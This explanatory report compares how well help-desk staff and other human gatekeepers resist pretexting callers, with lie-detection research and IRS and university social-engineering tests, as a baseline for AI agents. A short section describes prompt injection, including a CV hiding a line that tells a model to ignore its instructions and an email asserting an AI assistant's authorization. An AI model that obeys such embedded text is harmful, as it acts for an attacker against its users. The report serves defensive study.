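# How well human gatekeepers spotted pretexters, and what standard AI agents should meet

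## What is pretexting, and what does a gatekeeper have to decide?

Pretexting is using an invented identity or story to get information, money or access. A pretexter might call a bank pretending to be a customer, or a company's help desk pretending to be an employee who cannot log in. Pretexting is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people or AI agents into doing something harmful. The gatekeeper is whoever decides whether to grant the request, such as a help-desk technician, a call-centre worker, or any employee who could reveal a password.

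AI agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions such as resetting a password, now do some of this work. Attackers have already taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant (Krebs on Security, 2026). A company that puts an agent in the job will want to compare it with the staff who did it before. That requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task. A baseline is hard to find because the gatekeeper's task involves several different decisions.

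The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, says the word "pretexting" comes from the private investigation industry. In April 1999 the FTC sued an information broker for obtaining people's bank details by pretexting and selling them. Later that year, Congress banned obtaining bank customers' information by false statements, in what is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* added criminal penalties for obtaining phone records this way. *Word Watch* (2006) found the term in a 1992 computer magazine, but credits its wider fame to the Hewlett-Packard scandal of 2006, in which the company's chair hired investigators to spy on other board members.

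### How it differs from phishing and prompt injection

The digital-identity *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines phishing as luring someone, usually by email, to a counterfeit site or service where they reveal information that lets the attacker pose as them. Bulk phishing sends one lure to thousands of people and needs only a few to respond. A pretexter targets a particular gatekeeper with a tailored story, and can answer questions or call back the next day. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives separate figures for phishing and pretexting. It describes pretexting as building a trusted relationship "through concocted scenarios", frequently by voice but also by email or text, so the channel alone doesn't distinguish the two. An email in the chief executive's name asking one accountant to pay one invoice is closer to pretexting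 than to bulk phishing, and some real cases are borderline.

Prompt injection is an attack that works only on AI systems, in which the system reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. This can work because the model only predicts what text comes next and has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text.

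A candidate who invents a degree on the same CV is making a false claim that, if true, would be a good reason to shortlist them. The hidden line, by contrast, works only if the model treats the candidate's text as an order from the recruiter.

Attackers mix false claims with hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. It reprints an email that poses as a follow-up to last Thursday's meeting, then asserts that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. The distinction is still worth keeping because help-desk staff have long experience with false claims but none with instructions hidden in a CV. Figures for people can therefore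 serve as a comparison for an agent that faces a lying caller, but hardly at all for one that faces a document containing hidden instructions.

### A call to the help desk

Suppose a technician on a company's IT help desk takes a call from someone who says she is Marta Lind, from accounts. She says she has replaced and wiped her old phone and now can't log in, because the system requires a code from an app that was on it. She asks for a new password and for her new phone to be registered to receive the codes, and she mentions that payroll closes at five.

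The technician asks for her employee number, date of birth and manager's name, and she knows all three. The technician resets the password and registers the phone. The caller then logs in as Marta Lind and can see and approve everything that Marta Lind can.

Marta Lind is invented, but criminals use the method. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory revised with partner agencies in July 2025, describes a criminal group of that name whose callers posed as employees. They persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move login codes to a device the criminals controlled. The group often spreads the work over several calls. It first learns what a help desk requires for a reset, then collects the details for one employee, and then asks for the reset. Much of the other information it needs comes from social media and leaked databases. The caller may well know in advance which questions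 the technician will ask.

Whether the caller is lying is a poor guide to what the technician should do, although people usually have this in mind when they ask whether staff can spot a pretexter. The real Marta Lind may lie about how she lost her phone because she is embarrassed that she left it in a bar, and she should still get her reset.

Whether the caller is Marta Lind is a separate question, and NIST's terms for it don't refer to honesty. In those terms, a name given over the phone is a "claimed identity", meaning one that nobody has checked yet. Authentication means proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a registered phone, but this caller is asking for help because she says she has lost hers. Account recovery therefore requires the desk to establish identity without the normal proof. The technician in the example fell back on personal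 facts, which show only that the caller knows things about Marta Lind. In the 1999 case, according to the FTC, the pretexters would often give a bank the account holder's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, then claim to have forgotten their checkbook and ask about deposits that did not exist.

The gatekeeper still has to decide whether she is entitled to what she asks for. Even if she is the real Marta Lind and is telling the truth, she may have left the company on Friday, or may want rights in the payroll system that her job does not carry. The rules may also forbid the desk to fulfill such a request by phone for anyone.

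A test at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows that a gatekeeper can be suspicious of a caller and still misjudge what the caller is entitled to. In December 2004, auditors from TIGTA, the Treasury inspectorate, posed as the IT help desk and called 100 IRS employees, who were the gatekeepers in this test. They asked each employee to give a username and change their password to one the caller suggested. TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) reports that some employees hesitated but went ahead because their managers approved. The managers were genuine and sincere, but the IRS rule against revealing a password applied whatever the other person's position. FCW's *IRS employees fall for faux password scam* (2007) reports that when TIGTA repeated the test that year, employees said they had not thought changing a password was the same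 as disclosing it. Practice at judging callers would not correct that misunderstanding of the rule.

### False acceptance and false refusal

The technician can err by granting a pretexter's request (a false acceptance) or by turning away a legitimate requester (a false refusal). On this call, a false acceptance gives a criminal an account in the finance department, and a false refusal leaves an employee locked out and the payroll late. How often each error happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of all requests that come from pretexters.

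Suppose the technician can judge a caller only by manner and story. Pretexters arouse somewhat more suspicion on average than honest callers, but the groups overlap because honest employees can sound nervous and practised liars can sound calm. The technician can only choose how much suspicion is enough to refuse. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell the groups apart from their readiness to say yes. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) applied the theory to phishing emails. Participants who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, but they need not have been any better at telling which emails were phishing.

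An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the desk takes 1,000 calls and 10 are from pretexters, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that levels of suspicion follow a bell curve of the same width for pretexters and honest callers, but the pretexters' average is one standard deviation higher.

| The technician refuses when suspicion is | Pretexters let in, of 10 | Legitimate callers refused, of 990 |
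|---|---|---|
| two standard deviations above the honest average | 8 | 23 |
| one standard deviation above it | 5 | 157 |
| anywhere above it | 2 | 495 |

Telling the help desk to be more careful moves it to a lower row of the table. Fewer pretexters get in and more colleagues stay locked out, but the technician is no better at telling them apart. If half the callers were lying, the same overlap between honest and lying callers would let this technician judge about 69% of them correctly, well above the average of about 54% in lie-detection experiments.

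In general, if a desk takes N requests, with a base rate b of pretexters, a false acceptance rate a and a false refusal rate r, it lets in N × b × a pretexters and turns away N × (1 − b) × r legitimate requesters. When b is small, the second number is much larger than the first. At the middle setting, the technician refuses 162 callers, of whom only 5 are pretexters, and anyone who got that feedback would probably become less careful.

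External verification means checking a claim through something the requester does not control, such as a registered device, a call to a number on file or a record. The technician could hang up and call the number the company has for Marta Lind. If she still has that number, she can answer the call, and a pretexter ordinarily cannot. This reduces both errors, because the outcome no longer depends on how the caller sounds.

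Such checks can also fail. If the real Marta Lind's new phone came with a new number, the technician's call won't reach her and she has to wait. The FBI also describes criminals who persuaded mobile carriers to transfer a victim's number to a SIM card the criminals held. The technician's call would then reach the pretexter. The gatekeeper also has to act on the result of the check. Some of the IRS employees looked for the caller's fictitious name in the agency's address book, failed to find it, and changed their passwords anyway.

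### What the evidence counts

Laboratory experiments, tests on staff and breach statistics all bear on how well people resist pretexters, but they estimate different parts of that arithmetic.

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or hear statements, about half of them false, and are scored on the share whose sincerity they judge correctly. They usually have no record to look up and no rule to apply, and the proportion of lies is presumably far higher than at any working help desk. An overall score also doesn't show whether people more often believe lies or doubt honest statements. People tend to judge messages true more often than they are, which is called truth bias, so they may do well on honest statements and badly on lies. How well people judge a message can also differ from how well they act on it. Canfield and colleagues had people decide whether an email was phishing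 and, in a separate task, how to respond to it, and performance differed between the tasks.

Tests on staff at work measure the compliance rate, the share of tested staff who did what the pretexter asked. The equivalent for AI agents is the attack success rate, the share of simulated attacks in which the agent took the harmful action. People can behave very differently from how they expect to. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has summarised experiments in which 40% of employees installed software for an unknown caller and 59% handed a stranger their office key. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, nobody said they would install the software and 3% said they would give up the key.

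In 2004, IRS auditors got what they asked for from 35 of the 100 employees they called. Some of those employees doubted the caller but complied anyway, so not all 35 failed to notice the lie. The test also gives no false refusal rate, because every call was a pretext. An employee who refused every request, legitimate or not, would have had a perfect score.

It is also a mistake to treat a compliance rate as a fixed property of a workforce. In the 2007 repeat, 61 of 102 employees complied. In *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, a Senate Finance Committee memo to reporters, the chairman's office extrapolated from this result to almost 60,000 susceptible employees and contractors out of 100,000. That extrapolation requires a representative sample and a stable rate. But the 2004 auditors had picked their 100 people by judgement, not at random, and the rate had halved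 after TIGTA found 71 of 100 employees willing in 2001, before rising again.

Breach statistics cover only attacks that succeeded. Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party, and found pretexting in 6% of the more than 22,000 breaches in its 2026 edition. That total includes breaches in which nobody was deceived, so if criminals break in more often through software flaws, as they did in that year's data, pretexting's share can fall even though gatekeepers do no better. The statistics also leave out calls that a technician refused and legitimate employees who could not get a reset. A help desk that turned away 99 pretexters and let in one would add one breach to the total, the same as a help desk that met only one pretexter and let that one in.

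## How accurately do people tell lies from truth?

Psychologists have run lie-detection experiments since at least 1941. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, and most later work starts from its figures. The 24,483 judges classified 54% of statements correctly on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they believed slightly more than half of the lies they heard.

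The speakers in these experiments are usually students, who make true or false statements, for example about their opinions or something they witnessed. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 speakers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges did not know the speakers and had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges or gave them an aid such as a polygraph. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, half the statements were lies.

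This design tests only what people can tell from a stranger's words and manner, without most of the other evidence a help-desk technician could use. The judges had no time to check anything or think it over, and they did not know what the speaker stood to gain. Bond and DePaulo list these as limits of the research. They add that experimenters made everyone lie, even people reluctant to do so, whereas outside the laboratory some people lie much more readily than others. A pretexter has chosen to lie and may have made the same call many times.

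Average accuracy varies little between studies. The worst group of judges scored 31% and the best 73%, but the extreme scores came from small studies, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points. They attributed the occasional report of 70% accuracy to chance.

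The judges distinguished lies from truth much less well than the technician in the invented example, whose suspicion averaged a full standard deviation higher for pretexters than for honest callers. In Bond and DePaulo's data the equivalent gap averages 0.24 standard deviations, and with a gap that small, even the best threshold classifies only about 55% of statements correctly when half are lies. Bond and DePaulo object to calling the ability trivial, since the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists study, but an effect of that size can still be useless to a help desk.

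### From the laboratory to a telephone call

Most of the judges watched video with sound, whereas help desk staff usually hear only a voice, but this difference seems to have little effect on accuracy. Accuracy averaged 54% with sound and picture, 53% with sound alone and just over 50% with silent video. In experiments that compared the media directly, judges who had only the audio or a written transcript did about as well as those who had both sound and picture. The laboratory rates are therefore a reasonable first guess at accuracy on a phone call, and perhaps in a typed chat.

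Other features of a pretexter's call make the task harder than the average experiment. The pretexter has usually prepared, and when researchers varied whether speakers had time to prepare, judges found prepared lies harder to tell from truths. Prepared statements also sounded more honest. The technician is part of the conversation, and people are inclined to believe whoever they are talking to. Judges who were themselves in the conversation called 65% of statements true, against 56% for judges who watched someone else's conversation. In the controlled experiments, participants believed more than onlookers did, but there was no clear difference in accuracy.

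Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates stay within a few points of 50% even for high-stakes lies. Researchers have tested lies told by murderers and lies told under criminal interrogation. Critics of this research often object that students who lie for course credit don't give themselves away because they have nothing to lose, whereas a criminal might. The objection has some support: in 42 comparisons within experiments, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had a reason to want to succeed. But across the whole literature, accuracy was practically the same with motivated speakers (54%) as with unmotivated ones (53%).

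Motivation did make people look dishonest, including those who were telling the truth. This effect appeared on video but disappeared when judges only heard the speaker. An anxious employee who needs a reset before payroll closes may therefore sound no less honest by phone than a calm one, but a pretexter has the same advantage.

### Professionals and practised liars

People who meet liars at work seem to be no better than others at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 direct comparisons in which these experts and ordinary people judged the same statements. The ordinary people did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Across all the studies, experts scored 54.5% and others 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between the studies. Experts called 52% of statements true, while others called 56% true, so experience seems to have made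 the experts more sceptical without making them better at telling lies from truth.

Their expert group included police officers, judges, customs officials, job interviewers and auditors, but no help-desk or call-centre staff. The experts also lacked their usual tools. An auditor watching a one-minute clip has no accounts to inspect, so the result is weak evidence of how well auditors catch fraud. But it does make it unlikely that technicians learn to hear lies through years of answering calls.

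Individual talent for spotting lies does not help much more, because a lie's success depends more on who tells it than on who hears it. Bond and DePaulo examined differences between individuals in a second meta-analysis, published in 2008. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) summarise its main result, that speakers differ more in how believable they are than judges do in how accurate they are.

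To explain this, the communication researcher Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that some people come across as honest and others do not because of a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions. For most people, this demeanour has nothing to do with whether they are telling the truth. Levine attributes the few points above 50% to a small number of very bad liars who give themselves away. If that is right, the average may overstate how well people detect pretexters, because very bad liars are unlikely to last long as pretexters. This is an inference, since none of these averages comes from professional pretexters.

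The 2008 result also makes any human baseline harder to interpret. If two companies test their help desks with different callers, one desk may score better only because its caller was less convincing.

### Why accuracy is so low

For a long time, the usual explanation for why people are bad at spotting lies was that they look for the wrong signs. A survey asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, and in 51 the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. But liars look away about as much as anyone else. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested this explanation against a simpler one, that liars behave so much like honest people that there is hardly anything to see.

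They first examined what judges respond to, rather than what people say in surveys. Across 153 groups of speakers, they correlated 66 features of behaviour and manner with the judges' verdicts. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15 with being judged a liar. The correlations were much stronger for seeming competent (−.59), ambivalent (.49) or plausible (−.47).

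Hartwig and Bond then compared 57 of these features with evidence on how liars really behave. The features that made judges suspicious were mostly ones that had some connection with lying, but the connection was weak. The average strength of the features' relation to judges' verdicts was .25, compared with .09 for their relation to actual lying, so people read too much into signs that carry little information.

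A method called the lens model allowed them to estimate how much each problem contributes. It treats behaviour as a lens through which the judge sees whether someone is lying, and it splits accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = (how well behaviour predicts lying) × (how well behaviour predicts the verdict) × (how well the two predictions match)

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Accuracy here is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. The last factor is .93, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong mixture of signs. Raising it to 1 would lift accuracy only from .21 to .23. A judge who also applied the signs with perfect consistency would reach .36, the maximum possible with the behaviour that researchers have measured. In studies of other kinds of judgement, the available signs predict the right answer with an average correlation of .80.

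The .93 is less certain than the other numbers. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly, so they calculated it from the rest of the equation, assuming that the errors in the two predictions are uncorrelated. If those errors are as correlated as is usual in other fields, the figure falls to between .73 and .86. Even then, the weakness of the signs limits accuracy the most.

So teaching people better signs cannot achieve much, and Street (2015), in *ALIED*, says training increases accuracy modestly. In 30 experiments that compared trained judges with untrained ones, the gain averaged about a third of a standard deviation. Training helped people detect lies but did almost nothing to help them recognize truths. Courses on what people say helped more than courses on how they look or sound. Liars tend to give fewer details, for example, but the correlation is only about .2, and a pretexter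 who has collected an employee's number, date of birth and manager's name can supply plenty of details.

### Truth bias and two explanations of it

Truth bias explains most of the gap between the 61% and the 47%. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's data called about 57% of statements true, although usually only half were. Someone with no ability to detect lies who called 57% of statements true at random would be right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. The judges scored about four points higher on each. Levine calls the higher accuracy on truths the veracity effect.

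Laboratory experiments may understate how trusting people are, because experimenters repeatedly ask the judges whether a statement is a lie, and nobody asks a technician that at the start of a call. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people don't even consider that someone might be lying unless something triggers suspicion. Presuming honesty serves them well because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work otherwise, but it also lets an occasional lie succeed. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to misinformation and to people's dealings with AI, and treats checking the facts as the best way to establish whether something is true.

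Street agrees that believing people is usually sensible but doubts that belief is a default. He argues that people weigh what they know about a particular statement against what they know about similar situations. If the statement offers little to go on, they guess from the situation. Since people mostly tell the truth in daily life, the guess is usually "true", but it can also be "false". Street cites research in which police officers, who expect people to lie to them, leaned towards disbelief. He also cites research in which people judged statements false as quickly as true. If they had to overcome an initial belief first, judging a statement false should take longer.

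He also objects that truth-default theory is hard to test. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspicious can be called a trigger afterwards. Levine replies to the evidence on disbelief that he has never seen a bias towards it in his own data, even in an early experiment where people were deliberately made suspicious. Bond and DePaulo's findings on experts fall between the two positions. The experts were warier than other people, but on average they still called slightly more than half of the statements true.

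If Street is right, telling technicians that criminals are calling help desks this month should change how they judge the next caller, at least for as long as they remember it. If Levine is right, technicians may never think of such general knowledge during an ordinary-sounding call, and something in the call itself has to make them doubt the caller. A company could test this with its own staff. But neither theory gives much reason to think that suspicion alone makes people better at telling who is lying. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, with a correlation of −.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to the groups differing in suspicion but little in skill.

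### What the rates imply for 1,000 callers

The veracity effect means that a single accuracy figure depends on how many of the statements are lies. Hee Sun Park and Levine published a formula for this in 2001:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

When half the statements are true and half are lies, the laboratory accuracy rates of 61% for truths and 47% for lies average to the familiar 54%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis using truth-default theory and considers the implications of these near-universal 50–50 designs.

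Suppose the help desk again takes 1,000 calls, 10 of them from pretexters, but the technician now judges callers as the laboratory judges did. For simplicity, assume that every legitimate caller tells the truth. The table compares this desk with one where half the callers are pretexters.

| Of 1,000 callers | 500 are pretexters | 10 are pretexters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexters flagged as lying | 235 | 5 |
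| Honest callers flagged as lying | 195 | 386 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | about 1% |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 54% | 61% |

When 1% of callers are pretexters, only about 1 in 80 of the callers the technician flags is a pretexter, even though the technician is no worse at telling lies from truth. Overall accuracy rises to 61%, because most callers are now honest and people judge honest callers more accurately than liars. A technician who believed every caller would be right 99% of the time but stop no pretexters, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of any gatekeeper.

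These numbers show what would happen if the laboratory rates held in a workplace. They are not a forecast, because no help desk could treat 386 honest employees in every thousand as liars. Real staff use a different threshold and flag far fewer callers.

Raising the threshold would not solve the technician's problem either. With the average gap of 0.24 standard deviations, and assuming as before that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width, a technician who flags only callers who seem more suspicious than 99% of honest ones would catch only about 2% of pretexters. About 10 honest callers in the thousand would also be flagged, which is tolerable. But in 5,000 calls the technician would stop roughly one pretexter out of 50, and about 54 of every 55 flags would still be wrong.

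The base rate can also depend on how the desk's staff behave. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose their targets should prefer the most trusting ones. A company that becomes less careful because it rarely meets pretexters may therefore attract more of them.

### When people do well

People can detect lies very accurately under some conditions, and in all of them they have more to work with than the speaker's manner.

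Bond and colleagues told judges about the speakers' incentives. In their first experiment, 32 students each had to describe a high-school course that was either their favourite or their least favourite. A fellow student told them they could claim to like it or to dislike it. One answer would let them leave at once, and the other would make them watch a clock for 15 more minutes, a task they had already done once. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them.

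Another 61 students watched recordings of these instructions followed by the descriptions, and judged 99% of the descriptions correctly. In a second experiment, judges who saw only the descriptions got 58% right and those who saw only the instructions got 97%, which suggests that nearly all of the accuracy came from knowing the incentive.

The set-up contributed a lot to the near-perfect scores. The incentive was perfectly reliable because everybody followed it. To know which answer was the lie, the judges must also have been able to tell from the instructions whether the speaker really liked the course. A technician has no such help. The real Marta Lind and someone impersonating her both want the new password and both say they are Marta Lind, so knowing what the caller wants doesn't help the technician tell them apart.

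Incentives are more useful for deciding which requests need extra proof than for deciding which callers are honest. A caller who asks when the help desk closes has little reason to lie about who they are, but one who asks to move an employee's login codes to a new phone would gain control of an account by lying. It makes sense to ask the second caller for more proof, even if they sound honest.

The third experiment suggests a reason to ignore a speaker's manner when better information is available. Judges who had only the incentive information scored 97%, while those who also watched silent video of the speaker scored 76%, perhaps because some of them trusted their reading of a face over a sign that was almost never wrong. The first experiment found no such loss when judges could also hear the speakers, so seeing someone's behaviour does not always reduce accuracy, but it did not improve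 accuracy in either experiment.

Knowing about the situation can also help people tell lies from truth. Bond and colleagues describe experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw, published in 2010, in which some judges learned what people normally do in a situation or read a preliminary report on a crime before hearing a suspect's denial. Those judges were more accurate than judges without the background, apparently because they compared the statement with what they knew. Street adds that the background helped only when the experimenters encouraged people to pay attention to the context.

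Some of this applies to a help desk. A technician who knows that the accounts department got new phones last week, or that payroll closed yesterday, can notice when a caller's story does not fit. But an outsourced call centre may know almost nothing about the people it serves. The pretexter will also try to learn the context, and the technician has an advantage only while they know something relevant that the caller does not.

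Some questions can produce new evidence, but Levine has found that merely questioning someone makes the questioner more likely to believe them and no more accurate at judging whether they are lying. This "probing effect" also occurs in people who only listen to the questioning. They find the same answer more convincing when it follows a question. A routine set of security questions could therefore make a technician more confident in a pretexter, whether or not the answers prove anything.

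In experiments published in 2010 and 2014, Levine and his co-workers found that questions that drew out useful information improved accuracy. Street counts work by Levine's group among the few studies in which people came close to perfect scores. Levine's explanation is that expertise is knowing what to ask in a particular setting, and has little to do with passively watching for signs of lying.

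On a help-desk call, a good question is one that the real employee can answer, a pretexter cannot research, and the technician can check. A pretexter can research a date of birth. "What did you last contact us about?" works better if the desk keeps a record that nobody else has seen, though honest employees may well have forgotten the answer. A vague question about why the phone was replaced may produce a fluent story that nobody can check. The technician also has only a few minutes and other callers waiting, whereas an investigator can prepare, probe and return to an earlier answer. Levine's findings support asking better questions on a call, but they do not show that a technician under those conditions would get near-perfect results.

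Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. In a survey published in 2002 by Park, Levine and three colleagues, people described how they had discovered a lie. According to Bond and colleagues, the participants mostly mentioned information from third parties, physical evidence and confessions, and rarely the liar's behaviour or speech. Bond and DePaulo add that the discoveries often came days, weeks or months after the lie.

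A survey like this can only cover lies that people eventually discovered and still remembered. It gives no detection rate, and people may have forgotten small lies they saw through at once. But its results fit the experiments well, since people had little success detecting lies from a stranger's manner in the laboratory and rely on other information in their own lives.

The delay in discovering lies is a problem for gatekeepers. A friend's lie may still be worth knowing about a month later, but a pretexter who gets a password needs it for only an afternoon. Confessions come too late to inform the gatekeeper's decision. Third parties and records can help if the technician consults them during the call or makes the caller wait. For example, the technician can ring a manager on a number from the company directory, and the manager can say straight away whether Marta Lind has replaced her phone.

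## How often did ordinary staff give way in tests?

In three tests, many IRS employees gave a stranger on the phone control of their accounts, although they could look up callers in an address book. Such a directory helps only if the employee acts on what it shows. Checking identities is part of the job for the mobile-carrier staff whom researchers have asked to move a phone number to a new SIM card, but it was not the IRS employees' job, and the test call interrupted their other work.

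### Three tests at the IRS

In August 2001, the Treasury inspectorate TIGTA and a contractor asked employees only to change their passwords, and 71 of 100 were willing. Callers also asked for usernames in 2004, when 35 of 100 employees were willing, and in 2007, when 61 of 102 complied.

Chance alone does not explain these swings. If the groups had been random samples, a change as large as the one from 35% to 60% would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But TIGTA hand-picked the 2004 group to be consistent with the 2001 test and small enough to call within two days. Part of the change could therefore come from which employees answered, and part from the scripts, which were similar but may not have been equally convincing.

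The timing of the second test may also have helped staff resist. The IRS held a Computer Security Awareness Week that ended on 3 December 2004, and TIGTA made its calls that month. If awareness campaigns work only briefly, 35% may be lower than the agency's usual rate.

After the 2005 report, the IRS stepped up its awareness programme, adding a quiz game in the style of *Jeopardy*, according to Computerwoche's *Beyond posters*. The share of staff who gave way then rose. InformationWeek's *Easily Tricked, IRS Employees Fail Password Audit* quotes the inspectorate's conclusion that the corrective actions "have not been effective". The tests can't establish that, because they had no comparison group of employees who missed the programme. The 2007 result might have been worse without the programme.

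FCW reports that only 8 of the 102 employees in the 2007 test contacted the appropriate offices to report the call or check whether it was genuine. Of the 41 who did not comply, at least 33 therefore told nobody who could warn the others.

If employees refuse a pretexter but don't report the call, the caller can try someone else. Suppose each employee decides independently. If 60% comply, a caller who tries two of them has an 84% chance of at least one success. At 35%, three calls give a 73% chance. Even at 9%, eight calls give a better than even chance. A low compliance rate therefore protects an organisation much better if the first person to refuse also reports the call.

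### Doubting a caller and refusing one

Some of the 35 employees who complied in 2004 had searched the address book without success or waited for a manager's approval. Others had never heard of social engineering or did not know the password rules. Some were willing to help in any way once the caller mentioned the help desk, and some were having network problems at the time, so the call made sense.

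TIGTA gives no count for any of these reasons, and people who have just failed a test may not explain themselves accurately. TIGTA reports that some employees admitted knowing that they should not share a password, while an official quoted by Datamation said, "Most everyone knew they weren't supposed to do it." That is hard to reconcile with the employees who said they did not know the rule. Employees might claim not to know a rule to excuse themselves, but they might also claim to know it to look competent.

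Still, the employees who searched the address book already doubted the caller, as lie-detection training tries to teach, and what they found supported their doubt. Making them more suspicious would have helped little. They needed to know that a missing name was reason enough to stop, and perhaps needed an easy way to end the call without accusing a colleague of fraud.

Asking a manager was also sensible, but it worked badly because the manager knew no more about the caller than the employee did. Calling the help desk's published number would have shown whether the call was genuine.

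*A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, also describes someone who questioned a request but still complied. The researchers called students at the University of California, Irvine, who had agreed to receive a scam call within the following three months. One student asked the caller, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" but provided it later in the call.

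People can also refuse without suspecting the caller. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each took three calls from an AI voice bot, which tried to obtain sensitive information in one of them. The bot failed with 116 participants. Of those, 48 did not turn the caller away. They said that they were not authorised to give out the information and offered to transfer the call, or asked for the request by email.

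Some of the 48 may have believed the caller. A secretary who thinks the caller is from human resources can still say that such requests have to go through someone else. That reply protects the information without requiring the secretary to judge the caller's honesty, and it is easier to say politely than "I don't believe you".

Deferring may also just pass the decision to a colleague. The bot hung up when a participant deferred, but a human pretexter could have accepted the transfer and tried again with the colleague, this time with an internal referral. Deferring stops the attack only if the colleague can check the caller's identity or refuses the request.

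### How long a warning lasts

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested whether the effect of a warning wears off. Four students called 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The callers said the researcher's computer was sending spam and that removing the cause would take two or three minutes. They then asked the researcher to open a website, enter their employee number, and download and run a program.

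One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet on how phone scams work and how to respond. Their staff also got a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Of the 26 people who received no warning, 12 (46%) ran the program, compared with 1 of the 11 warned one week earlier (9%) and 6 of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55%).

The result is striking, but it depends on very few people. One more person running the program would have doubled the rate in the one-week group. Bullée and colleagues report that this group differed significantly from both others, but they used a test that is unreliable for groups this small. Under Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, the probability of a difference at least this large is about 6% for each comparison if the warning and its timing had no effect. This is slightly above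 the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

The researchers assigned the leaflet to departments at random, but after the calls they counted only people who remembered receiving it as warned and put those who had forgotten it in the unwarned group. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, which would make the leaflet look more effective than it was.

The group called two weeks after the warning included only people who still remembered the leaflet, but six of them ran the program anyway. They apparently did not connect the leaflet with the call. This fits Levine's view that people seldom consider deception until something in the conversation prompts them. The low rate after one week fits Street's view that general knowledge about a situation shapes how people judge what they hear. With eleven people in each group, the test is too small to settle the dispute.

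University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) gives results from Bullée's doctoral thesis for 92 employees in the phone experiment. Of those who received no warning, 40% complied, compared with 17% of those who received one. The thesis concludes that awareness campaigns help only in the short term.

A warning also helped when the request came in person. In an experiment on 118 University of Twente employees, 31 people visited offices and asked each employee for their key, following a script. Of the employees who had not been warned, 62.5% handed it over, compared with 37% of those who had. The university's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports that visitors often received the employee's whole set of keys, including those for home and car.

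Half the visitors also used authority to get the key, but it made no significant difference. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points, so authority may still help a pretexter somewhat. But most unwarned employees gave up a key whether or not the visitor used authority, so a stranger seems to need little more than a plausible request.

Harris and colleagues looked for fading in the warning's effect over a longer period and found none. Of the students they called one to two months after the warning, 30% gave the information, compared with 32% of those called after two to three months. The warning may have worn off before the first calls, as the Twente results would suggest. It may also never have had an effect, but the researchers could not test this because every student received the warning.

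In the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, the warnings were only minutes old. They gave four groups of 60 people increasingly explicit instructions:

| Instructions to the "secretary" | Gave the sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what to withhold, such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
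| A new video saying that the company has suffered phone attacks and employees must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Telling people exactly what to withhold seems to have helped more than telling them that criminals had attacked the company. The effect of the last step was small enough that it could be due to chance. The groups also took part one after another, so they may have differed in other ways. Even so, a third of the people given the strongest warning disclosed the information only minutes later, and forgetting is unlikely to explain that.

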